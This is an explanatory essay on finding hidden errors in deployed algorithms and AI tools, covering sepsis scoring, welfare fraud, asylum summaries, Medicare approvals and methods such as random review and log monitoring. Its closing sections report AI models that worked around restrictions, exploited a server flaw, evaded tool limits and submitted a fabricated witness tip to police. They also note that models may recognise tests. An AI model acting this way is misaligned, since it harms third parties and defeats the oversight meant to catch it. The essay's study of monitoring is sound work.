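Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) used their access to records at the University of Michigan's hospital to check Epic's sepsis prediction model. Of the 38,455 hospital stays they examined from 2018 and 2019, 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. It also flagged more than 6,000 stays without sepsis.

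Patients could not complain about a sepsis score they did not know existed. Staff saw false alarms, but these alone did not show that the score was failing, because any alarm sensitive enough to catch a dangerous illness will produce some. When the score missed a case, staff had no alert to question, and a doctor who recognised sepsis unaided would treat it with no reason to check the earlier score. Someone had to collect every sepsis case, including those without an alert, to find the misses, and no single doctor sees them all.

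The alarm could also seem better than it was because its inputs included antibiotic orders. If a doctor suspected an infection and prescribed antibiotics, the score could rise, and the alert would appear to confirm the doctor's judgement. The model raised an alert for a patient who had not received timely antibiotics in only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The alarm might therefore have given staff useful information in about 7 per cent of cases.

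Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals can tune the second version of the model, which Epic released in 2022, to their own historical data. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

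The usual measure of such a model's accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Version | Who tested it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First | Epic, at three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| First | University of Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 |
| First | Three outside studies combined | 0.65 |
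| First | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second | Epic, at three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| Second | Four health systems, 2026 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The combined figure comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which pooled results on more than 900,000 patients and found that the results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. A hospital could therefore learn little about its own alarm from another hospital's results.

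The second version did better than the first at all four health systems, but when the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could miss many more cases or produce far more alerts.

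Even this careful study left out some sepsis cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10 to 30 per cent of sepsis cases at each site. Their definition of sepsis also required staff to have taken a culture and given antibiotics, so if the model did not flag a patient and the doctors did not suspect an infection, the patient would not count as a missed case.

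As of August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Publishing an audit does not guarantee that it reaches every operator of the product.

### A welfare-fraud score in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the model, which scored about 30,000 residents a year using 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, family circumstances, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions.

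People under investigation knew that officials were asking questions, but they did not know they had been selected because of their scores, and they could not compare those scores with anyone else's.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used freedom-of-information law to obtain the model and the data behind it, and described the results in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Constantaras, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). Having the model let them change one characteristic of an invented recipient and calculate a new score without submitting a fake claim. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise a person's score.

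A higher score for one group does not by itself prove discrimination, because groups can differ in how often they receive money they are not entitled to. But the developer had trained the model on past investigations. If officials had scrutinized some groups more closely, they would have found more errors in those groups, and the model could have learned to give those groups higher scores. An auditor would need results from investigations of recipients the city had chosen at random to distinguish between the two explanations.

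Rotterdam's audit office had already warned in 2021 that the model could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. The city later decided not to bring the model back because it could not rule out bias. The audit therefore did more to stop the model than the journalists did, but their work showed the public how the model treated particular kinds of people.

### AI summaries in UK asylum cases

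The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two generative AI tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and the other answers officials' questions about conditions and policy in the claimant's country. Both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Home Office rolled out the policy tool nationally in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

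A claimant is the best person to check a summary of her own interview. If she described two periods in detention and the summary mentioned only one, she would probably notice immediately. But the Home Office does not tell claimants about the AI tools that summarise interviews, and according to an earlier Open Rights Group briefing, claimants cannot see or correct the summaries. Even if a refusal letter repeated the mistake, she would have no reason to think software had caused it.

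Officials could report the omission instead, but they are unlikely to notice it if they rely on the summary without rereading the whole transcript. The summary saves time because it lets them skip that rereading.

Open Rights Group got its information through two members of Parliament, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, who submitted 11 written questions and two letters to ministers between March and August 2026. It also used six freedom-of-information responses. The group campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions, so it is not a neutral auditor, but much of its evidence comes from the government itself.

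In the Home Office's pilot, 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and the department removed them from the trial. Spot checks after the rollout found a higher error rate. Between April and July 2026, Home Office experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries. Such a small percentage can still be a useful sample if it includes enough cases and staff choose them at random, but it does little for the people whose summaries no expert checked.

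The government replies that a person always makes the decision. In an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris called the summary tool an aid that officials cannot use to decide a claim. In another answer there, he cited user testing before the rollout, an inbox where officials can report problems, and a log of questions that auditors can examine. Experts also continue to test the policy tool, according to Parallel Parliament.

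The immigration law site EIN reported that in the Home Office's pilot, the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes per case and the policy tool saved 37, and that a review found no apparent effect on the quality of decisions. That finding is only partly reassuring, because the department had removed the faulty summaries from the pilot, whereas in live use an official has to spot them.

Human review was not very reliable before the tools arrived. AIDA's *Regular procedure*, part of a European database on asylum systems, cites a National Audit Office report on UK asylum decisions in the year to May 2025. Of the decisions sampled, 42 per cent had significant errors or failed the quality check. That year ended before the national rollout of either tool, so the figure is not evidence against the AI. It does suggest that having a person decide is a weak safeguard, and that an audit of the AI would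 need to compare its cases with similar ones where officials worked from the transcript alone.

### Medicare's AI-assisted approvals

Doctors complained early and repeatedly about WISeR, a new approval system in Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. WISeR covers treatments that the government considers prone to waste, such as some knee operations and implanted nerve stimulators. Since January 2026, doctors in six states who provide these treatments under traditional Medicare have had to either request approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Six private companies use AI to help assess the requests.

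Patients may know little about WISeR before it affects them. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who learned on one of his two-and-a-half-hour trips for back injections that he now needed approval. Doctors are much better placed to complain because they submit many requests, know which company reviews them and notice when an answer does not come.

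In January, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, requested records under the Freedom of Information Act from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued in March, according to Healthcare Dive. The lawsuit produced about 1,000 pages by September. In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*.

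In the first batch of records, EFF found that two of the companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, had denied more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS expects a response within three. On a feedback form, doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited.

Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that the October batch included letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, and Zyter had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that it had received several complaints and that some of the company's letters were blank or incomplete. It also questioned the pattern of Virtix's denials. Innovaccer had failed to open its online portal even after an extension. Genzeon accepted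 responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and said they had not affected clinical reviews.

Complaints helped CMS find administrative failures within weeks, because doctors could see a missing letter or a long delay without knowing anything about the AI. The records do not show how many of the 20,000 denials were wrong, or how many of the wrong ones the software caused. WISeR targets treatments that CMS believes often have little benefit, so many denials may have been correct. Approvals are hard to interpret too, because Innovaccer had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready.

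The government's main reply is that a qualified clinician must confirm every denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the agency audits the companies' decisions, and that doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. CMS can also withhold payment from a company that performs badly, or remove it from the programme. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes that the agency published its defence before the October release. EFF replies that outsiders cannot tell whether the clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

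That question matters more because of how the companies are paid. They earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they deny a request, and low quality scores reduce their payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF. A company loses its payment for a denial if an appeal or resubmission overturns it, but someone has to challenge the denial first. If the appeal rate matched the 11.5 per cent in Medicare Advantage, and nobody resubmitted a request, a company would keep its payment for at least 88 per cent of denials even if every appeal succeeded. Resubmitting is easier than appealing, so the real share could be lower, but this safeguard still relies on complaints.

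To measure wrongful denials directly, independent clinicians would have to reread a random sample of the medical files without knowing the company's decisions. EFF asked for any tests of the software's accuracy and bias, according to its case page, but it says important questions about the AI remain. CMS and four of the companies did not answer written questions from Think Global Health.

### How hidden problems come to light

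Doctors knew that WISeR existed, which is a large advantage in detecting failures. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined campaigns against 40 algorithms, 24 of which had been abandoned by at least one organisation. Some campaigns began only when outsiders discovered that the system existed. Pittsburgh, for example, had been trying out crime-prediction software for more than a year before a public report mentioned it. Other campaigns began when someone found evidence of harm from a system people already knew about.

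Organisations dropped algorithms in consumer products more quickly than those they used to make decisions about people who might not know about them. Researchers found that systems used on people without their knowledge could go undiscovered for months or years. This directly supports the idea that systems are corrected later when the people affected don't know about them, although the researchers compared a varied set of cases, not matched pairs of visible and hidden systems.

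Publicity often mattered as much as the evidence. Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped a tool for screening child abuse reports about two weeks after an Associated Press story. By then, a pilot had been running for four years. Courts were much slower. In Idaho, lawyers for people receiving home care spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement over an algorithm that set care budgets.

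Stopping a system usually did not help the people it had already harmed. In most cases, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organisation had reviewed its past decisions. For example, employers did not rescreen rejected CVs. An applicant who did not learn of the error while the software was running would probably not learn of it afterwards.

### Getting hold of the records

What an audit can measure depends largely on how the auditors get the records. Cooperation from the hospitals produced the strongest evidence, because they had both the score and the later health of every patient. Freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits mostly produce documents that already exist, so a court order to release an agency's files will not provide an error rate that the agency never measured.

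| Route | Example | What it can provide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Care-management score, sepsis alarm | Outputs and outcomes for individual people | The operator can refuse |
| Freedom-of-information request | Rotterdam, UK asylum tools | Contracts, internal figures, sometimes the model | Usually covers public bodies only |
| Lawsuit | Medicare | Documents that an agency has withheld | Slow, and needs lawyers |
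| Official inspection | Rotterdam's audit office | Access that does not depend on goodwill | Inspectors must choose to look |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Non-public data for approved researchers | Does not cover most embedded models |

Public bodies can also refuse part of a request for records. The Home Office withheld the instructions that govern its summary tool and redacted parts of its data protection assessments. Rotterdam disclosed much more. Most employers, banks and private software suppliers have no duty to answer such requests, so an audit of a CV filter would probably need the employer's agreement, a regulator or a lawsuit.

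Official inspectors can sometimes demand records without waiting for a complaint, but they may not be examining whether the AI's decisions were right. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress before launching it. This conclusion helps in judging whether CMS followed the law, but it doesn't show whether the denials were right. Open Rights Group has asked for the UK's immigration inspector to examine the asylum tools, and says no independent inspection has yet taken place.

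Auditors who cannot get the records can sometimes rebuild part of them. Johnson and colleagues describe how legal aid groups and researchers in Missouri worked with home care nurses to complete assessments for 1,200 patients, so that they could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect those patients' care. They were able to do this before the state began using the algorithm because Missouri had published its plans.

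### Researcher access to large platforms

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must give eligible researchers access to public data, such as posts and view counts. Approved researchers can also request unpublished data, which could include records of what a ranking system showed to different groups.

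A researcher who wants non-public data applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that the data will be secure. The regulator then sends the request to the company, which has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if releasing it would endanger security or confidential information. This process avoids one weakness of voluntary cooperation because the company does not choose its auditor.

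Researchers have been able to use this procedure since 29 October 2025, when its detailed rules took effect. No published audit seems to have used it yet to measure wrongful rejections by a ranking system. The older right to public data has already led to disputes. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

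The research must concern "systemic risks", such as threats to fundamental rights, public health or elections. A study of whether a very large search engine hides independent news outlets would probably qualify. The article would not help the electrician whose listing appears on the sixth page if the website for finding tradespeople has too few users, and it does not cover hospital scores, welfare models or employers' CV filters.

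### Which systems get an audit

The proportion of hidden AI systems that are faulty cannot be estimated from these cases, because auditors tend to investigate systems that already look suspicious and journalists are more likely to publish a fault than a clean result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems have a serious fault, and auditors get records for 20 suspicious systems, 15 of which have one. Three-quarters of the audited systems are then seriously faulty, compared with one in ten overall, and the other 85 faulty systems remain undiscovered.

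Uneven access to records can also lead audits to understate the problem. A hospital that opens its records to researchers may be more careful than one that refuses, and Rotterdam had already stopped using its model when the journalists published their findings. The worst systems could belong to operators that keep no useful records or successfully resist requests for them.

Studies that collect many cases have the same problems. Johnson and colleagues searched incident databases, among other sources, and chose cases with enough public information to reconstruct what had happened. Their 40 cases therefore could not include an algorithm that an organisation quietly dropped or that nobody outside discovered. To estimate an overall failure rate, a regulator would need to draw systems at random from a complete register, obtain the records of each and publish every result, including those that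 showed no failure. Current government registers are too incomplete for that.

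## How can an operator find errors when nobody complains?

An operator can find hidden errors by having people re-examine a random sample of the cases its system rejected. A few hundred reviews are often enough for a useful estimate of how many rejections are wrong. Automated checks are cheaper and can run continuously, but many detect only changes, so they can miss a fault present from the start. Language models are sometimes easier to check because they leave a written record of their work, but someone still has to search it.

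### Records that cover only the people who got through

In the invented CV filter example, the employer learns how the people it hired turned out, but not how the people it rejected would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded correct answer for a case, and past decisions determine which cases have one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias. If only some patients get the definitive test, their results can misrepresent how accurate a diagnosis is.

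Suppose a filter passes 20 of 100 applicants, and 16 of those 20 turn out to be good. The employer's records show that the filter was right about 80 per cent of the applicants it passed. That figure would be the same whether the 80 rejected applicants included no good ones or 40. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research that encountered the same problem in hiring, credit, child welfare, medical testing and content moderation.

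*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that an operator can still look for from outcomes that never occurred. If a patient was never tested for a tumour, the hospital can still do the test. Errors are harder to find when a person never received a loan, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid it and a reviewer can only judge what would probably have happened.

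Lenders have an inexpensive way to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, called reject inference. They build a model from the borrowers they accepted and apply it to the applicants they rejected. However, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that lenders cannot determine the average error across all applicants this way without extra assumptions. For example, a bank that has never lent to anyone without a fixed address must base its guesses about such people entirely on borrowers who have one.

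Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it under-represents, but this can't help if the sample contains none of them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even if the records contain all the relevant information. They suggest using experts' decisions as stand-in answers where they consistently agree. This is sensible when the experts are right, but it would preserve any mistake they all make.

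The records often lack something the decision-maker saw, such as how a defendant behaved in front of a judge. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that analysts can sometimes still calculate a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, they must assume that the records contain enough information to explain who was selected, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection. An operator can make both assumptions true by selecting some cases at random.

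### How many rejections to reread

The CV filter wrongly rejects 2,000 of the 80,000 people it turns down each year, or 2.5 per cent. If recruiters reread 120 rejected applications chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrongful rejection is

1 − 0.975^120 ≈ 0.95

If they find no errors, the manager can be about 95 per cent confident that the filter wrongly rejects fewer than 2,000 people a year. After a year without complaints, the manager could rule out only totals above 6,000, as calculated earlier.

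She needs a larger sample to estimate the number. A sample of 400 would contain about 10 wrongful rejections. If it contained exactly 10, the true share would probably lie between 1.2 and 4.6 per cent, which is roughly 1,000 to 3,700 people a year. That range is wide, but she can use it to decide whether the filter needs attention. At ten minutes each, the 400 reviews would take one recruiter about two working weeks.

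The precision of an estimated error rate depends mainly on how many cases are reviewed, so the 0.3 per cent of asylum summaries that the Home Office checked could still be a useful sample.

Rare errors can be serious, but they take much more reading to find. If the DWP's letter scanner missed one vulnerable person in every 1,000 letters it did not flag, staff would have to read about 3,000 of those letters to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. At 25,000 letters a day, the scanner would miss up to 25 vulnerable people daily.

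### Reviewers make mistakes too

People who reread CVs will also get some of them wrong. Suppose recruiters recognise 80 per cent of wrongful rejections but object to 3 per cent of correct ones. The table shows what they would find in a sample of 400.

| | Number in sample | Number that reviewers call wrongful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections | 10 | 8 |
| Correct rejections | 390 | 12 |
| Total | 400 | 20 |

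The recruiters appear to have found an error rate of 5 per cent, which is twice the true rate. The manager can correct for this if she knows how often they make each kind of mistake:

true share = (share called wrongful − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the correction gives (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 0.026, close to the real 2.5 per cent. But a small error in the assumed rates can change the result a lot. If she wrongly believed the recruiters' false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, she would get 5.1 per cent. To measure the rates, she could slip in some CVs that a panel of experienced recruiters had already assessed carefully.

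She should also mix in applications that passed, so that the recruiters can't tell what the filter decided. A recruiter who knows that every CV on the pile was rejected may look for reasons to agree. Hiding the decisions doesn't help if the recruiters and the filter have the same bias, which is quite likely if the developer trained the filter on recruiters' past choices. If both mark people down for a gap in employment, the recruiters will find nothing wrong with those rejections.

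### Letting a few rejected cases through

Rereading a CV shows whether an applicant looked qualified, not whether she could do the job. To learn more, the employer could send a random 1 per cent of rejected applicants, or 800 a year, to interview without telling the interviewers which candidates had been rejected. About 20 of the 800 would be people the filter had wrongly rejected. The interviewers might still be biased, but they would have much more information than the filter had.

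This would be expensive, and it would also waste the time of the other 780 applicants. The employer could save money by giving near misses a better chance than applicants with very low scores. Each qualified person it finds then represents

1 ÷ her chance of selection

rejected people like her. For example, suppose that 10,000 of the 80,000 rejected applicants are near misses, and that half of the 2,000 wrongful rejections are among them. If near misses have a 2 per cent chance of an interview and everyone else has a 0.2 per cent chance, the employer holds about 340 interviews. It can expect to find 20 qualified near misses, who represent 50 people each, and two qualified low scorers, who represent 500 each. The estimate is 20 × 50 + 2 × 500 = 2,000. Half of it depends on just two people, so one more or fewer would change the total by 500.

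Stripe, which processes online card payments, has used this approach to test its fraud detection. In a 2015 talk, Michael Manapat, then at Stripe, described letting through a small random share of the payments that the company's model would normally block, so that Stripe could see which were fraudulent.

Whether a lottery is acceptable depends on how it affects the people it lets through and everyone else. An unnecessary interview is a minor inconvenience. A loan to someone who can't repay it may leave her in serious debt, and a fraudulent payment harms a shop or a cardholder. An operator can exclude the riskiest cases from the lottery, but then it learns nothing about errors among them. It may also seem unfair to let chance decide which of two similar applicants gets an interview, although an erratic filter already does much the same thing, and the employer learns nothing from it.

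### Planting cases with known answers

An operator can also test the system with cases for which the operator already knows the right result. The employer might write 50 CVs that any competent recruiter would pass and submit them every week, removing them before they reach a real shortlist. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Because the 50 CVs stay the same, any change in their results must come from the system. If 48 passed last week and only 31 pass today, the supplier may have changed the model or someone may have altered a setting. This check is particularly useful to operators who buy their software, because a supplier can update it without them noticing.

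Planted cases are less useful for estimating the overall error rate, because they cover only the problems someone thought to include, and tidy invented CVs may be easier to read than real ones. If none of the 50 planted CVs includes a career break for illness, they can all pass every week while the filter rejects real applicants who have had one. The employer can improve the set by adding every wrongful rejection it finds through random review, with names and other identifying details changed.

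Some language models can detect a test, so they may handle the planted cases more carefully than their ordinary work. Taking most of the wording from real cases should make the planted ones harder to recognize, but the operator can't be sure that the model hasn't recognized them.

### Comparing results across groups

An operator can easily calculate the share of each group that a system accepts, because this doesn't require knowing which decisions were correct. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* makes this point and warns against comparing error rates using only the people whom a system accepted. An employer that knew its applicants' ages could compare the hiring filter's pass rates for people under and over forty in an afternoon, even if no applicant had complained.

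But equal pass rates can hide unequal errors, as in this invented example.

| | Under forty | Over forty |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 250 | 250 |
| Applicants who pass | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongful rejections | 50 | 150 |

The hiring filter passes 20 per cent of each age group, so comparing pass rates would not reveal a problem. Yet it wrongly rejects three times as many applicants over forty as younger ones, because it often picks the wrong people from the older group. Even a perfect filter would produce unequal pass rates if one group had a larger share of qualified applicants. The employer can tell these situations apart by rereading a random sample of rejected applications from each group.

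Many operators also lack the information they need for the comparison. An employer may not ask about ethnicity or disability, and applicants may reasonably refuse to answer if it does. Those who refuse may differ from those who answer. The comparison also leaves out any group the employer did not think to define.

### Watching for drift

Drift detection compares recent cases with those from an earlier period when the operator believes the system worked well. If the new cases look different, the system may be handling situations its developer did not prepare it for. The operator can run this check every day without knowing the correct answer to any case.

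One common measure is the population stability index. The analyst sorts the cases into categories and adds up, over all the categories,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if nothing has changed. By a common rule of thumb, a result below 0.1 means little change, and a result above 0.25 means a large one.

The rule can be misleading. Suppose the share of applicants with an employment gap rises from 10 to 20 per cent, perhaps after a wave of redundancies. The index is

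0.1 × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.10) − 0.1 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.08

so the employer would see "little change". But if the filter wrongly rejects people with such gaps, it is now harming about twice as many of them.

Drift detection works best against sudden technical faults, and many apparent changes in the outside world turn out to be mistakes in the operator's own software. For instance, a program that converts CVs to plain text might start losing every second page. No applicant could know that the filter had read only half of her CV, but the average document length would drop overnight, and a simple alarm would catch it.

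The same alarm would miss a filter that had lost the second page since the day it was installed, because nothing would have changed. It would also miss a change in the right answers if the applications looked the same. For example, if the employer starts to need people who can manage a remote team, last year's standards may be wrong for this year's CVs. The alarm can also respond to harmless changes, such as the arrival of new graduates every summer. An operator that tests 50 features a day, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm on each, should expect two or three false alarms daily, and its staff may soon stop investigating them.

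Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the problems that make it hard to monitor whether AI systems work as intended. They also leave open how often to monitor. Daily checks find a broken converter sooner, but checking whether the filter still selects good employees may require waiting a year for the new hires' first performance reviews.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

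Some methods try to estimate accuracy without any correct answers. The simplest uses the model's confidence. Many models give each case a probability, p, that the answer is yes, and the system passes a case if p is above one half. The probability that the decision is right is then p for a case that passes and 1 − p for a case that fails. The estimated accuracy is the average of these figures:

estimated accuracy = sum of the probabilities that each decision is right ÷ number of cases

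Here is the calculation for five applicants. The last column shows what might happen after the job changes.

| Applicant | Model's probability that she is qualified | Decision | Estimated chance the decision is right | Real chance after the job changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Pass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | Pass | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | Reject | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | Reject | 0.8 | 0.5 |
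| E | 0.1 | Reject | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The estimated accuracy is 82 per cent. This is a fair estimate if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 30 per cent of the people it scores at 0.3 are qualified, and likewise for every other score. The method also works under some kinds of drift. For example, if more applicants with uncertain cases like C's arrive, the estimate falls, as it should.

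An accuracy estimate based on the model's own probabilities fails when the relation between CVs and correct answers changes. Suppose the employer drops its university degree requirement, so many people whom the filter still rejects are now suitable. Real accuracy falls to 64 per cent, but the estimate remains 82 per cent because the CVs and the model's probabilities are the same as before. No calculation based only on the model's inputs and outputs could reveal the difference.

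Selective labels cause a second problem. To check calibration, the employer needs to know how people with each score turned out, and it knows this only for A and B. So its confidence that C, D and E were unsuitable is untested, and these are the people it may have wrongly rejected. In a 2023 medical study, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Corbin and colleagues found that testing models only on patients with known answers can substantially bias estimates of how the models will perform on everyone.

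Confidence-based estimates can also miss errors when a model is well calibrated for the wrong target. They could have rated the care-management score described earlier as accurate, because it predicted costs well even though it understated Black patients' needs. These estimates are useful as an early warning between human reviews, but they are not a substitute for the reviews.

### Searching a language model's logs

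A language model that summarises letters, drafts replies or looks things up on websites as part of a workflow usually leaves a log of what it received and produced, and often of the steps in between. This makes some of its errors easier to establish than a CV filter's. In the earlier asylum example, the log would contain both the summary that left out a period in detention and the original text that mentioned it.

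No team can read millions of logs, so operators increasingly have another language model read them first. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described doing this on a very large scale after its models gained access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

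According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts in which Claude had access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting files to share with METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

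The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected the 9.2 million (about 2 per cent) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as serious. Finding the four is some evidence that the method worked, although the company knew about them when it designed the search. The initial scan would have missed any failure that left no sign of internet access.

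A model that judges logs also makes mistakes, and they matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 summaries leave out something important. A judge that catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good summaries would flag

800 + 4,950 = 5,750

If 1 per cent of 100,000 summaries were bad, an AI judge that flagged 80 per cent of the bad summaries and 5 per cent of the good ones would produce 5,750 flags. Only 14 per cent of those flags would be correct, and the judge would miss 200 bad summaries. The operator could still recover the true error rate with the correction used for human reviewers: (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 per cent. But if the judge flagged 4 per cent of good summaries instead of 5, the same 5,750 flags would imply an error rate of 2.3 per cent. The operator therefore needs people to check a random sample of both flagged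 and unflagged summaries to find out how reliable the judge is.

Two copies of the same model may also share a blind spot. If a model wrongly classifies a detail as unimportant and leaves it out, a second copy may approve the omission for the same reason. A judge from another developer might reduce this problem, but it could have learned similar habits from similar data. Rao and colleagues describe several questions as unsettled, including how much to rely on automated monitoring and how much on people.

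### Logs that operators may not be free to read

Anthropic could search those transcripts without reading customers' conversations, because they came from sources such as its own tests and training. But a benefits office's logs contain details of people's illnesses, debts and relationships. Reviewing them can expose the same people the review is meant to protect, particularly if the office sends the logs to an outside company.

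The office can limit who has access to the logs and remove names before anyone reads them. This protects people only partly, because an unusual illness in a small town may identify someone without a name. Removing too much also makes errors harder to find. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether a summary got an applicant's family circumstances wrong if someone has deleted them from the transcript.

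Deleting old logs also protects privacy, but it makes past failures impossible to investigate. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so a rule to delete transcripts after six months would probably have destroyed the evidence. An operator could delete most logs quickly and keep a small random sample for longer, under tighter security. It could then still estimate old error rates, but it could not find everyone the system had harmed.

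The software's developer may have the skill to analyse logs but no right to see a customer's data, and the customer may have nobody who can analyse the logs it holds. Unless their contract makes one of them responsible for the analysis, each may assume that the other is doing it.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

In 2026 an error by Claude went unnoticed for more than two months because nobody outside Anthropic had recognised it and nobody inside had yet read the log. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an automated test that required it to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the witness form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the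 page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of the killer.

The police could not complain about the AI's tip because their system marked it as spam and did not forward it to investigators. Even an officer who had read it would have had little reason to suspect an AI. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model left the name and contact fields blank, so the tip would have looked like one from an anonymous witness.

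Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Novaknown reports that Anthropic had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered less risky until last. That order was sensible if the company could not review everything at once, but it meant that unexpected failures in tests considered low-risk would be found last. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

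Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, covers this case and several others. The models had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and used URL-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and said it had notified every US government agency involved. A spam filter in Philadelphia did much to limit the impact of the false tip.

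A monitor needs to look for more than broken rules. The test's instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked each action against that list could easily have approved the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that most of the behaviours it disclosed were "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. A reviewer looking only for that pattern might also have missed an invented witness statement on a form the model was free to use.

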